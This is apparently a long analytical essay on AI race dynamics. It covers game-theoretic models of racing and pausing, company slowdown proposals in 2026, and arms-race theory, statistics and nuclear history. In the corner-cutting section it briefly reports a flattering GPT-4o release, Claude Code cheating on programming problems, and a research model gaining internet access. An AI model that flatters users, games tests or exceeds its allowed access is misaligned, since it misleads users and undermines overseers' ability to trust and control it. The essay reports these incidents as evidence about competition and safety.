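- People gradually hand control to AI under competitive pressure.

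These arguments rest on different assumptions, so an advocate of racing who disproved one would still have to answer the others. Winning the race may also be less valuable than it looks, because AGI might not let its owner dominate anyone.

They accept that racing could make sense against an opponent who was certain to race. But they think such certainty is implausible, and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. The lack of any public sign of a Chinese crash programme gives their view some support. Their case would be much weaker if Beijing would start one regardless of what Washington did. They also report an argument for speed unrelated to rivals. Safety researchers may need powerful AI systems to study and to help with the work, in which case slowing down would improve safety less than it seems to.

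Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* when a state would stop work on superintelligence purely out of self-interest. In their model, a leader and a laggard each choose between racing, which carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and pausing for maximum safety. They measure the harm from losing control of a superintelligence relative to the value of a safe victory, and allow the harm to be larger.

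If that cost is high enough, both states pause whatever the other does. If it is low and the two are close together, both race. In between, each would pause if it trusted the other to do the same, much as in the RAND report's coordination game. The model also has a region called "Subversion", in which the leader pauses because it fears catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the laggard sees a chance to overtake and races. A leader's caution can therefore tempt the other side to speed up, which is close to what Amodei fears China would do if American companies used up their lead.

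Two states can sustain a pause more easily when winning the race would bring less of an advantage, and when neither is sure that superintelligence can be built. Confident predictions that it is a few years away could therefore make a race more likely, even if they are wrong.

The argument is weakest in its evidence about what governments believe. Roussel and colleagues take their 15 per cent from surveys of AI researchers, which measure expert opinion, not how often such projects fail. They cite open letters and opinion polls to argue that people are becoming more afraid of losing control of AI, but the officials who would have to order a pause may not share those fears. They concede there seems to be little room for a moratorium at present. Two of the seven work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for one.

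If these models are right, how leaders talk about defeat matters a great deal. Aschenbrenner wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" in the race to AGI. Anyone who believes this has an e close to 1 in Armstrong and colleagues' terms and should accept large risks to avoid losing. Someone who thinks second place means buying AI from abroad for a few years has a much lower e and should be far more careful with the same technology.

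### Evidence of corner-cutting

The best evidence that competition reduces safety comes from companies. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage points out that by 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all stated in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if rivals relaxed theirs.

Brundage also reports that by 2025 companies were typically giving outside testers a few days to a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held models back for many months. Better testing methods could explain some of the change. But Brundage argues that if they explained all of it, companies would be fixing more known faults before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and Anthropic's Claude Code was caught cheating on programming problems. Companies might have missed these faults even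 without competition, so the examples are only suggestive.

His evidence on security is stronger. RAND researchers found that the leading companies were years away from keeping out skilled state hackers, though they expected to build extremely capable systems within months or years. A hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI in 2023, and in 2024 the US authorities charged a Chinese national with stealing AI trade secrets from Google. Poor security defeats the purpose of racing because a rival can steal the leader's model instead of building its own.

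Brundage expects the damage to grow as AI improves. He predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He says fierce competition would make four crises more likely. The first is a "flash war", in which automated military systems react to each other so fast that fighting escalates before people can stop it, much as automated trading escalated the 2010 stock market flash crash. The second is a preventive attack by a state that fears a rival's future AI. The third is a catastrophic biological or cyber attack carried out with AI, and the fourth is a loss of human control over an advanced system.

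### Can companies slow down together?

When Amodei proposed his slowdown in September 2026, he warned that commercial incentives could spur "a race to the bottom". Sam Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging the US government to support international work on the tools needed for pacing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which Fudenberg and Koh finished that month, examines whether companies interested only in profit could slow down without the government making them.

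In one model, two firms can change speed at any moment, while safety research advances at a steady rate below their top speed. There is no danger as long as the most advanced AI stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, there is a continuing risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Only racing is stable if this risk is low, only pacing is stable if it is high, and either can last at levels in between.

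Suppose racing would make both firms' profits grow by about 10 per cent a year, and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. If racing also carried a constant risk of disaster above roughly 5 per cent a year, both firms would do better by slowing to the speed of safety research together than by racing. They may still race, because a firm that speeds up alone also takes profits from its rival.

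Secrecy makes this temptation worse. If a firm can hide new capabilities until it releases them, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, so it has more to gain by cheating. Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowledge increases danger seems to contradict this, but their teams choose a safety level once and can't respond to what others do, so knowing their position in the race only helps them decide how much risk to take. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to a rival's caution with their own, but only if they can see it.

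Being able to see what a rival does isn't always helpful. In *Racing to Ruin*, where stopping is permanent, Fudenberg and Koh show that a firm may prefer to wait until it has seen its rival stop. When news travels faster, a firm gives up less by waiting, so two firms that would have stopped at once may no longer do so. Distrust can also prevent stopping. If each firm thinks it likely enough that the other is a "crazy type" that will never stop, neither stops, and disaster is certain.

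Companies did slow down at times in 2026, though mostly on their own. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning (Axios, August 2026). It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet, according to its November paper *Managing frontier AI risk*. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman wrote that this came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI" (The Rupture Brief, 2026, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*). At the end of November, Amodei revealed that Anthropic had also delayed training (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). These episodes show that a company can stop briefly without ruining itself. But OpenAI's September pause was an emergency stop after a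 specific failure, and a company might find it much harder to hold back for months while its rivals carried on.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and critics held this against it in a public statement that November, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). In the first RAND table, a side that keeps such a commitment stays at baseline whatever the other side does, and earns 30 if its rival races. By September Amodei was asking everyone to slow down together, which earns 60 in the same table.

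Agreeing on what to limit is the hard part. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed industry-wide limits based on a model's perplexity (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of text after the first stage of its training. OpenAI tests its models on private computer code that it keeps out of the training data. Lower scores are better, and OpenAI's fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 when its models began solving open problems in mathematics. Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would agree not to pass a first limit until they could monitor their AI well enough. Altman and Brockman took up the idea in an essay on 30 November, which Constantin (2026) describes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

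Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December that the companies' scores are not comparable, because each company tests its models on its own code. He also warned that a cap on the first stage of training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for good results, and that this "may be a more dangerous path". His example was two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, which both score about 0.904 but get 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. According to The Rupture Brief, Kaplan suggested placing outside evaluators inside the companies, while neither OpenAI essay mentions any outside check. Without one, a company would have to trust a number that only its rival can calculate. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this kind of secrecy makes cheating attractive.

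Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals who agree to hold back a product can look like a cartel to customers. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, claiming that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. The allegation is unproven, but the threat of similar suits gives companies a reason to avoid the direct talks that might build trust.

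Some critics also doubt the motives of a company that wants to slow a race it is winning. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observes that when Amodei published his proposal, Anthropic was beating OpenAI, had made a profit for two straight quarters and was preparing to go public. Karpf agrees that unrestrained competition is dangerous but doesn't think the industry should police itself. A slowdown could protect the leader's position, but a leader that truly feared disaster would make the same proposal, as the leader in Roussel and colleagues' model does when it pauses. Anthropic's market position is therefore weak evidence about its sincerity.

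### How company rivalry becomes state rivalry

The RAND model assumes that countries guide their companies' choices. But in the United States, companies have mostly made their own choices, and other countries may see their actions as national policy. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how America could reassure its rivals, gives several reasons why the distinction between company and state may not protect anyone.

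A company that builds AGI to beat a commercial rival could also give its government a military advantage that the government had not planned, because governments can buy what companies build. Private contractors already make most American weapons, and the US defence department has awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts with a ceiling of $200 million. Patell and Guest expect that the state and the AI companies may grow closer. Brundage predicts this too, and expects governments to help companies guard their secrets and build data centres faster.

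Foreign governments may also think a company is more closely tied to its government than it is. Google DeepMind built AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, as a private research project with no military purpose. It beat some of the world's best players in 2016 and 2017. Patell and Guest cite a 2025 study by Xiao, which found that Chinese military researchers regularly treated the company's abilities as part of America's national power. A company's announcement of AGI would probably have a greater effect on foreign governments than a Go program did.

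Competition among American companies could draw China into a race without either government deciding to start one. If OpenAI cuts its testing time because it is worried about Anthropic, a planner in Beijing may see only that American AI is advancing faster and with fewer precautions. China would then believe that the United States had chosen to accelerate, and according to the RAND table, its best reply would be to accelerate as well.

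Foreign governments probably respond less to a company's restraint than to its achievements. When OpenAI stopped training its best models for 11 days, its American competitors were free to continue, so a foreign government had little reason to think the United States was slowing down. Even Amodei's plan for a wider slowdown, which included tighter chip controls, struck Beijing as hostile.

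## Do arms races cause wars or prevent them?

States have always had to guess why their rivals were arming, and they can guess wrong. A Chinese planner, for example, could mistake commercial haste in California for American national policy. Theorists disagree about which wrong guess is more likely to end in war. Data from the past two centuries give some support to the view that arms races are dangerous. Military disputes have ended in war about one time in four or five when both sides had been building up their forces, and about one time in twelve otherwise. But most disputes that followed a build-up still ended without war, and when war did come, the same causes may have produced both the build-up and the war.

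### Two ways to misread a rival

In Jervis's spiral model, the security dilemma makes enemies of two states that want only to be safe, because each takes the other's response as proof of hostility. Glaser explains in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) that this can happen even when neither state is foolish.

Leaders make the security dilemma worse when they can't imagine how they look to others. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the example of a 1949 US Senate hearing on the treaty that created NATO. Senator Tom Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which only burglars need fear, and Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed. By this reasoning, the Soviet Union would object only if it was planning an attack. A government that thinks this way has no reason to hold back from arming, because it believes its weapons can alarm only states that plan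 to attack.

The deterrence model assumes a different kind of rival, one that wants to expand and will attack if it sees weakness. Holding back against such a rival is a mistake, and Jervis thought the British made it in the 1930s. Partly because of what they believed about the origins of the First World War, they assumed that Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances, and their efforts to satisfy him "helped destroy Europe". A state that misjudges its rival can therefore encourage an aggressor by trying to calm it, or turn a frightened state into an enemy by trying to deter it.

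An essay in the online defence magazine War on the Rocks gives a blunt modern version of the deterrence view. It asserts that arms races do not cause war, that every war after a build-up came from the weakness of the side that was attacked, and that American caution about arming would tempt Beijing to seize Taiwan. The claim about weakness is hard to disprove, since almost any country that has been attacked was, in hindsight, too weak to prevent it. Arming also does not always deter war. By 1939, according to History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?*, Hitler had accepted that the arms race had turned against him, and he risked a general war anyway.

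The AGI debate has a similar split. Ó hÉigeartaigh makes a spiral argument when he warns that talk of a race could create one. Amodei's case for keeping democracies ahead of China is closer to the deterrence model, because he expects an authoritarian state to exploit any advantage it gets.

### Attack, defence and telling them apart

Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on two variables, the first of which is whether attack or defence has the advantage. Attack has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the enemy's army and take its territory than to defend one's own.

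The balance between attack and defence affects both the arms race and the risk of war in a crisis. Suppose that 50 cents spent on defence offsets a dollar spent on attack. If one country adds $8 billion of weapons, its neighbour can restore its safety with $4 billion, the first country can answer that with $2 billion, and the race fades away. If defence costs more than attack, each response is bigger than the last. When attack has the advantage, striking first in a crisis also pays off, so even a state that wants peace may be afraid to wait.

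The second variable is whether other states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. If they can, a peaceful state can buy only the defensive kind, and a state that buys the other kind gives a warning. Combining the two variables produces what Jervis called four worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Weapons look alike** | Doubly dangerous | A security dilemma, but both sides may still be able to feel safe |
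| **Weapons look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible | Doubly stable |

Jervis thought most of history belonged in the top right box, since attacking is usually harder than defending but few weapons are purely defensive. Europe before the First World War came closest to the top left. Its leaders believed that attack had a big advantage, so they raced to mobilise before their enemies. They were wrong. Jervis argued that if they had understood the technology, they would have been in the safest of the four worlds, and nobody would have gained by striking first in the summer of 1914.

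It is unclear whether AI favours attack or defence, because a system that finds flaws in software can help an intruder break in or help the owner repair them. Telling attack from defence is harder still, since the same chips and models could design medicines, run factories or plan a cyberattack. That puts AI in the top row. Leaders who believe that superintelligence would be decisive have also placed themselves in the left column, even if they are wrong.

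*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) argues that a growing advantage for attack doesn't always make states worse off. It models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. In the model, states do best when defence is much stronger, because a few weapons are then enough to keep the peace. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, and somewhat better when its advantage is very large. The model's measure of welfare includes the cost of weapons as well as the cost of war, so the result doesn't mean that a very large advantage for attack would bring peace.

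### When a race settles down

In 1919 the British mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson described an arms race with a pair of equations. If x and y are the two countries' levels of arms, they change over time as follows:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

In the first equation, k is how strongly the first country reacts to its rival's arms, and a is how strongly the burden of its own arms restrains it. The last term, g, stands for grievance or ambition, which would make the country arm even if its rival had no weapons. The letters l, b and h mean the same for the second country. If ab is greater than kl, restraint outweighs reaction and the race settles at a steady level, but if ab is smaller, the race can escalate without limit.

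Suppose there are two pairs of countries, every country starts with 50 units of arms, and the grievance terms g and h are both 20. In the first, cautious pair, fear is weak (k and l are 0.2) and restraint is strong (a and b are 0.4). In the second pair, k and l are 0.4 and a and b are 0.2. In the first year, each country in the cautious pair adds 10 units out of fear, cuts 20 because of the burden and adds 20 out of grievance, ending with 60.

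| Year | Each country's arms, cautious pair | Each country's arms, fearful pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 60 | 80 |
| 2 | 68 | 116 |
| 3 | 74 | 159 |
| Long run | 100 | No limit |

The fearful pair could also disarm if goodwill replaced grievance. With g and h both at −20, the two countries would disarm from a starting level of 50 but race from 150. Whether they race can therefore depend as much on how much they have already built as on how they feel about each other.

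In Richardson's model, however, countries react automatically and can't attack, so a runaway race produces more weapons but not a war. In *Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon 2011), two states decide in each period whether to build another unit of arms and then whether to attack. An attacker wins if it has at least m times as many arms as the defender.

If the prize is valuable enough and the states are patient, both build until neither could win by secretly building one more unit. If an attacker needs three times the defender's arms to win, each state stops at one unit, because a second would give only a two-to-one advantage. If the attacker needs twice as many, each stops at two units, and if it needs 1.1 times as many, each stops at 11. If equal numbers are enough, they never stop. In all these cases the race keeps the peace, as the deterrence model predicts.

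In a second version, extra arms improve the odds of victory without guaranteeing it. If the safe level of arms is so high that reaching it would cost more than fighting, the states fight at once. This is more likely when technology favours attack and when the states are greedy for territory. Poor monitoring also raises the safe level, because a state can get further ahead before its rival notices.

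Unequal rivals are harder to predict. When a greedy state faces one that wants only security, war breaks out if the greedy state builds arms and the other happens not to, although Fearon thinks this is not very likely. When one state can build faster than the other, both may arm at first with no risk of war, but the risk appears later in the race. The United States can build faster than China because it has much more computing power, so a few peaceful years of competition would be weak evidence that later years will be peaceful.

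### Races that states need and races they don't

If arming can be either sensible or reckless, whether arms races in general cause war may be the wrong question. Glaser (2004), in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, asks instead whether a build-up was the best way for a state to protect itself. If it was, the state was right to arm, even if the race raised the risk of war, because its alternatives were worse. The danger came from the state's situation, such as having an aggressive neighbour, and would have existed without the race. But if the state could have been safer with fewer weapons, its build-up made war unnecessarily likely.

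Glaser applied this test to several twentieth-century arms races, including the naval contests between the world wars, and judged that nearly all the states had armed more than their security required. Germany's naval build-up before 1914 backfired by alarming Britain, which Jervis considered in many ways Germany's natural ally. Britain's foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that if Germany's fleet became superior, its army could conquer Britain, but that no British naval victory would bring Britain "any nearer to Berlin".

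By the same test, a crash programme to build AGI would be rational for the United States only if it made the country safer than the alternatives would. That depends partly on whether China would build AGI soon anyway. Even if it would, the United States might be safer defending its networks than racing.

States also learn about a rival from its build-up. The political scientist Andrew Kydd modelled an arms race in which neither side knows whether the other wants security or conquest. Since states bent on conquest have more reason to arm, an escalation should make even an unprejudiced rival more afraid. Holding back can be reassuring for the same reason. Kydd found that weak states, and those that racing and war would hurt especially badly, are the most likely to send this signal.

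But restraint is risky if the other side turns out to be aggressive. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, concludes that states can reveal peaceful motives without endangering themselves only when others can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones and neither attack nor defence has the advantage. If defence is much stronger, peaceful and greedy states alike buy defensive weapons, so a state must make a very large concession to prove its motives are peaceful. Offensive and defensive uses of AI are not distinguishable in this way, so a government that slowed its AI programme to reassure a rival would be putting itself at risk.

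### Counting disputes and wars

Researchers have tried to answer this question statistically. In *Arms Races and Escalation*, Wallace (1979) examined 99 serious disputes between major powers and used changes in military spending to identify which had followed an arms race. Of the 28 that had, 23 became wars, compared with three of the other 71.

Critics soon pointed out that Wallace's formula could count a one-sided build-up as an arms race. They also objected that he split the world wars into pairs of countries and counted each pair as a separate case, including the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945, when the war was already years old. In a 1983 study, Paul Diehl recoded the major-power disputes of 1816 to 1970 and found almost no connection between arms races and war. Roughly three-quarters of the wars in his data began without a mutual build-up.

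*Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (Sample 1997) then tested several definitions of an arms race on several lists of disputes. In every combination, disputes were more likely to become wars after an arms race, and leaving out the contested pairs from the world wars made little difference. A more recent dataset, *mmb_war*, gives a similar result for confrontations between long-term rivals, where a confrontation counts as a war if at least 1,000 people died.

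| Data | Became wars after a mutual build-up | Became wars without one |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| *mmb_war* | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

Diehl and Sample each ran several tests, and the figures given for each come from only one of them. Diehl's gap could easily be due to chance, because he had so few cases. If races made no difference, a gap as wide as Sample's would turn up only about three times in 10,000. Wallace's 82 per cent now seems to result from his method.

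All these percentages count only disputes that had already turned military. They leave out any disputes that an arms race prevented, so they can't properly test deterrence. In *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005) addressed this problem by identifying arms races separately from disputes, among pairs of rivals between 1816 and 1993. They found that rivals in an arms race had more disputes and more wars than rivals that weren't in one.

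The newest evidence, however, suggests that military spending helps prevent conflict. In *Military Spending and War*, Benmelech and Monteiro (2025) followed 161 countries over 75 years and found no rise in conflict in the first few years after a country increased its military budget. Ten years after a 12 per cent increase, a typical yearly change in their data, conflict was about 2 per cent less likely than average. They think the true reduction may be larger, since countries also spend more when they expect to fight.

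Most of that benefit came from fewer civil wars, though. When Benmelech and Monteiro looked only at conflicts between states, national budgets had no clear effect. They also examined pairs of countries that had been in conflict at some time since 1948. An 11 per cent rise in the two countries' combined spending made conflict 5.3 per cent less likely ten years later, but only when the analysis included indirect conflict, such as arming the other side's enemies. They found no significant effect on direct fighting between the two countries, though they had just 40 cases of it.

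Their study also doesn't isolate arms races, because combined spending rises by the same amount whether two countries arm against each other or one does all the spending. Their results are therefore compatible with those of Gibler and colleagues. Military spending in general may deter some conflicts, while competitive arming between rivals makes war more likely.

### Does the race cause the war?

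Even a reliable correlation would not show that racing causes war, because countries usually arm against those they already expect to fight. Suppose that bitter rivals go to war in 30 per cent of their disputes and milder ones in 5 per cent, whether they arm or not. If bitter rivals account for 80 per cent of the disputes that follow an arms race but only 10 per cent of the rest, then 25 per cent of the disputes that follow an arms race will end in war, compared with 7.5 per cent of the others. That is almost exactly the gap Sample found, even though arming has no effect on the chance of war in this example.

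Research on why arms races begin makes it a serious possibility that races and wars share causes. Arms races are expensive, so states should prefer to settle their differences before starting one. *Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races* (Rider, 2013) argues that states race when they are uncertain about each other, and that racing helps reveal what they don't know. Uncertainty and high stakes are also common explanations for war. In response to Sample, *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate* (Crescenzi and Diehl, 1998) called for tests of whether the link between arms races and war was direct, indirect or spurious.

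Gibler and colleagues compared rivals only with other rivals, which removes some of the difference between hostile and friendly pairs of states. Their statistical model also treated getting into a dispute and going to war as separate steps. They still found a link between arms races and war. Differences in hostility might partly explain it, because some rivalries are far more hostile than others and hostility is hard to measure. But hostility can also increase during a race, and if the arming causes that increase, it would be a cause of war.

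Barnum, Fariss and colleagues (2025) warn in *Measuring Arms* that missing and inaccurate military spending figures threaten the findings of earlier studies. Researchers must also decide what counts as an arms race. Gibler and colleagues listed one between Somalia and Ethiopia in the 1970s, but *mmb_war* excludes it because Somalia seems to have built up its forces for only one year.

Military spending and troop numbers are also poor measures of a race over technology. *Arms Technology Data (v1.0)* (Hariri and Wingender, 2025) records when every state adopted each of 29 military technologies since 1816, which could allow better tests. Even these tests would fit AGI imperfectly, because companies' spending on AGI doesn't appear in defence budgets and no country has yet used AGI in a war.

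### When a race is most dangerous

Theory and data agree most clearly that war is more likely when long-standing rivals both arm during a serious dispute. The theories explain why such rivals would expect the worst of each other, and their confrontations have become wars more often than others have. The United States and China fit this description because of their dispute over Taiwan, whatever happens with AGI.

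There is weaker agreement that a race is more dangerous when one side wants to change the existing order. Fearon's model predicts this. In Benmelech and Monteiro's data, a 12 per cent rise in spending made later conflict 3.6 per cent less likely for democracies and 0.84 per cent more likely for autocracies. The increase for autocracies is small, however, and an autocracy may not want to change the existing order.

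Theorists worry most about races in which striking first gives an advantage, but the statistical studies don't measure that advantage. The evidence for this danger comes from cases such as 1914, when leaders only believed that striking first would help them. In the race to AGI, the temptation to strike would depend on how much military power a lead seemed to offer and whether the side that was behind found out in time to act.

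## What does the nuclear arms race show, and where does the comparison fail?

The temptation to strike first rose and fell during the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union. It was strong in the 1950s, when a surprise attack might have destroyed most of the bombers a country needed to hit back. It weakened in the 1960s, as both sides hid missiles in submarines and buried them in silos. It grew again once missiles carried several warheads each. The superpowers never went to war with each other, but scholars still disagree about whether nuclear weapons or luck kept the peace.

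A race to AGI might not stabilize as the nuclear arms race did. The superpowers learned to count each other's missiles, and each came to believe that the other could retaliate after a nuclear attack. Nobody yet knows how to measure a rival's AGI capabilities, and AGI has no obvious equivalent of a second strike.

### Exposed bombers and the missile gap

For four years after the Second World War, only the United States had atomic bombs. Hermann argues that the Red Army restrained Washington in the crises of that period. Soviet troops could have overrun much of Western Europe in response to an American attack.

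By the late 1950s the United States and the Soviet Union both had hydrogen bombs, and many Western politicians and writers thought this alone made a major war almost impossible. Wohlstetter (1958) disagreed in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a RAND paper that *Foreign Affairs* published in revised form in 1959. He argued that deterrence depends on the force that would be left after an attack. One journalist had written that only a madman would attack ten American bombers carrying ten hydrogen bombs, even with 10,000 missiles. Wohlstetter calculated that each bomber would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving such an attack, even in a very strong shelter.

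Surviving an attack was also only one of six requirements for a retaliatory force. The force had to be safe and affordable in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to fire, reach enemy territory, get past the defences there and destroy targets that might be sheltered. American bombers were poorly placed to survive an attack. They spent only about 4 per cent of their time flying, though many people believed that a third of them were always in the air. A $16 million missile might destroy a parked squadron that cost half a billion dollars over five years. Even allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the attacker would destroy at least ten dollars' worth of bombers for every dollar it spent.

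The gain from striking first was therefore large. Wohlstetter did not think the Soviet Union was eager for war, but he pointed out that it had recovered from losing more than 20 million people in the Second World War. If its leaders faced a disastrous defeat elsewhere, or feared an American attack, they might see a surprise strike as the smaller risk.

Soviet rocket successes in 1957 made these fears worse. Americans began to worry about a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. U.S. intelligence agencies disagreed on how many intercontinental missiles the Soviet Union had ready to launch. A 1961 memo, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, gave estimates ranging from "a few" to 125.

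That September, after satellites had photographed more of the Soviet Union, the agencies estimated that it had 10 to 25 ICBM launchers. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) noted that Soviet propaganda had "assiduously cultivated an image of great ICBM strength". Air Force intelligence dissented, estimating about 50 launchers and predicting 250 by mid-1963. In October 1963 the agencies put the number at 105 to 120, according to another Office of the Historian document.

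Americans wrongly believed that a missile gap had given the Soviet Union more to gain from striking first. The Soviet Union had only a few unprotected launchers at fixed sites, so the United States had more to gain from a surprise attack. But Kennedy had already sped up the American missile programme, and Soviet leaders now had good reason to worry about their own forces.

### Cuba and the move to submarines and silos

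In 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, secretly sent medium-range missiles to Cuba, partly to make up for his shortage of long-range ones. Both sides now had more to gain from striking first. The missiles could hit American bomber bases with little warning, but they were also easy targets, and several of Kennedy's advisers wanted to bomb them before they were ready. Kennedy chose a naval blockade instead. Khrushchev withdrew the missiles in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to remove American Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Wohlstetter had warned in 1958 that Jupiters based so close to the Soviet Union would be very vulnerable to attack.

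Kennedy held back even though the Soviet Union did not yet have a secure second strike by later standards. The possibility that a few warheads would survive and reach American cities seems to have been enough to deter him. But neither leader had full control of events. American destroyers dropped signalling charges on a Soviet submarine, the B-59, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to one member of the crew, the captain ordered his men to prepare the torpedo for firing, and other officers, including Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it.

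The gain from striking first fell over the rest of the decade. The United States put Polaris missiles on submarines from 1960 and Minuteman missiles in concrete silos from 1962, and the Soviet Union later did the same. An attacker could not find all the submarines, and would usually need more than one missile to be confident of destroying one silo. Wohlstetter had been wary of the new weapons because a submarine might never receive the order to fire and small missiles might not get past strong defences. But the new weapons solved the bombers' worst problem, which was that so many could be lost at once.

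### Multiple warheads, missile defence and 1983

From 1970 the United States put several warheads on each missile, and the Soviet Union followed within a few years. This made silos less safe. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles in silos, and a warhead has a 70 per cent chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. If each missile carries one warhead, a country that fires everything destroys 700 missiles and has none left, while its enemy has 300. If each missile carries three, the attacker can aim two warheads at every silo using only 667 missiles. It destroys about 910 missiles and has 333 left, while its enemy has about 90.

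Multiple warheads therefore raised the gain from striking first, though submarines at sea could still destroy the attacker's cities.

Missile defence would have further increased the gain from striking first. In the example, a shield that could stop 200 warheads would make little difference against a full attack by 3,000, but it would stop most of the 270 warheads on the 90 missiles that survived a first strike. A defensive system can therefore make attacking more attractive. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited each superpower to two small defensive sites, which lowered the gain from striking first. An accompanying agreement froze the number of missile launchers but not warheads, so both sides kept adding warheads.

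The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002. James Fearon, in an essay for Kreps and colleagues, thinks the withdrawal and Russian worries about American defences helped produce Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences can't stop.

The temptation to strike first revived in 1983, mostly because Soviet leaders feared an American attack. In March President Reagan announced a plan for a national missile shield. The United States was also about to station Pershing II missiles in West Germany, within about ten minutes' flight of targets in the western Soviet Union. With so little warning, waiting for proof of an attack might mean losing the chance to respond. On 26 September a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. In November NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an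 exercise called Able Archer, and the Soviet Union put some of its nuclear-capable aircraft on alert. Historians disagree about how close the two sides came to war, but the danger came from the possibility that Soviet leaders would believe an attack was coming when no American leader was planning one.

### Why did the Cold War stay cold?

Robert Jervis and Kenneth Waltz attribute the long peace among the strongest states mainly to secure second strikes. In *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, Jervis observes that this peace had no precedent, and that severe crises between the superpowers had become about as rare as wars once were. *Long Live the (Nuclear) Revolution* (d'Ambruoso, 2021) summarises his theory that extra weapons add hardly any bargaining power once both sides can retaliate. In this theory, challenges to the existing order also become unattractive, because people usually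 fight harder to keep what they have than to gain something new.

Waltz wrote that "a minimal deterrent deters as well as a maximal one", a line quoted in The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, and he thought even poor countries could build a minimal one. On this view, racing beyond a small, safe arsenal wastes money but should not cause a war, because neither side can win one.

Fearon compares war between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side could win even if it cared less about the result. Nuclear weapons made war more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but it can deter an invasion because its leader would accept a very high risk of nuclear war to survive. War remains possible, especially over something both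 sides value highly, such as Taiwan.

The main difficulty for this theory is that the superpowers did not act as if they believed it. Green's *The Revolution that Failed* examines the years from 1969 to 1979, when each side already had far more weapons than it needed to destroy the other. The United States still sought an advantage by building missiles accurate enough to destroy Soviet silos, working at times on missile and civil defence, and planning for a long nuclear war. Green calls the arms talks "a wildly popular show about nothing" because they achieved so little, with the possible exception of the ABM Treaty.

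Supporters of Jervis and Waltz usually blame domestic politics, saying that the armed forces and hawkish politicians pushed through weapons the country didn't need. Green thinks there was also a strategic reason, because the balance was delicate enough for leaders to imagine that one side might gain an edge, or that the other side might believe it had one, and an edge could be useful in a crisis. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press make a related argument in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution*, which Avey (2023) reviews alongside Green's book. They argue that better sensors and more accurate weapons can undo a stalemate, so states keep competing to escape one or to avoid losing it.

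Scott Sagan worries more about the people and organisations that handle the weapons. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, he and Waltz start from the same Cold War record and reach opposite conclusions about whether more nuclear states would make war less likely. Sagan's research on the Cuban crisis helps explain his pessimism. One night a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at an intruder climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear. The alarm was wired wrongly at an airfield in Wisconsin, so it sent pilots there running to fighters armed with nuclear weapons, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate unfair because Waltz has to be right every time and Sagan only once.

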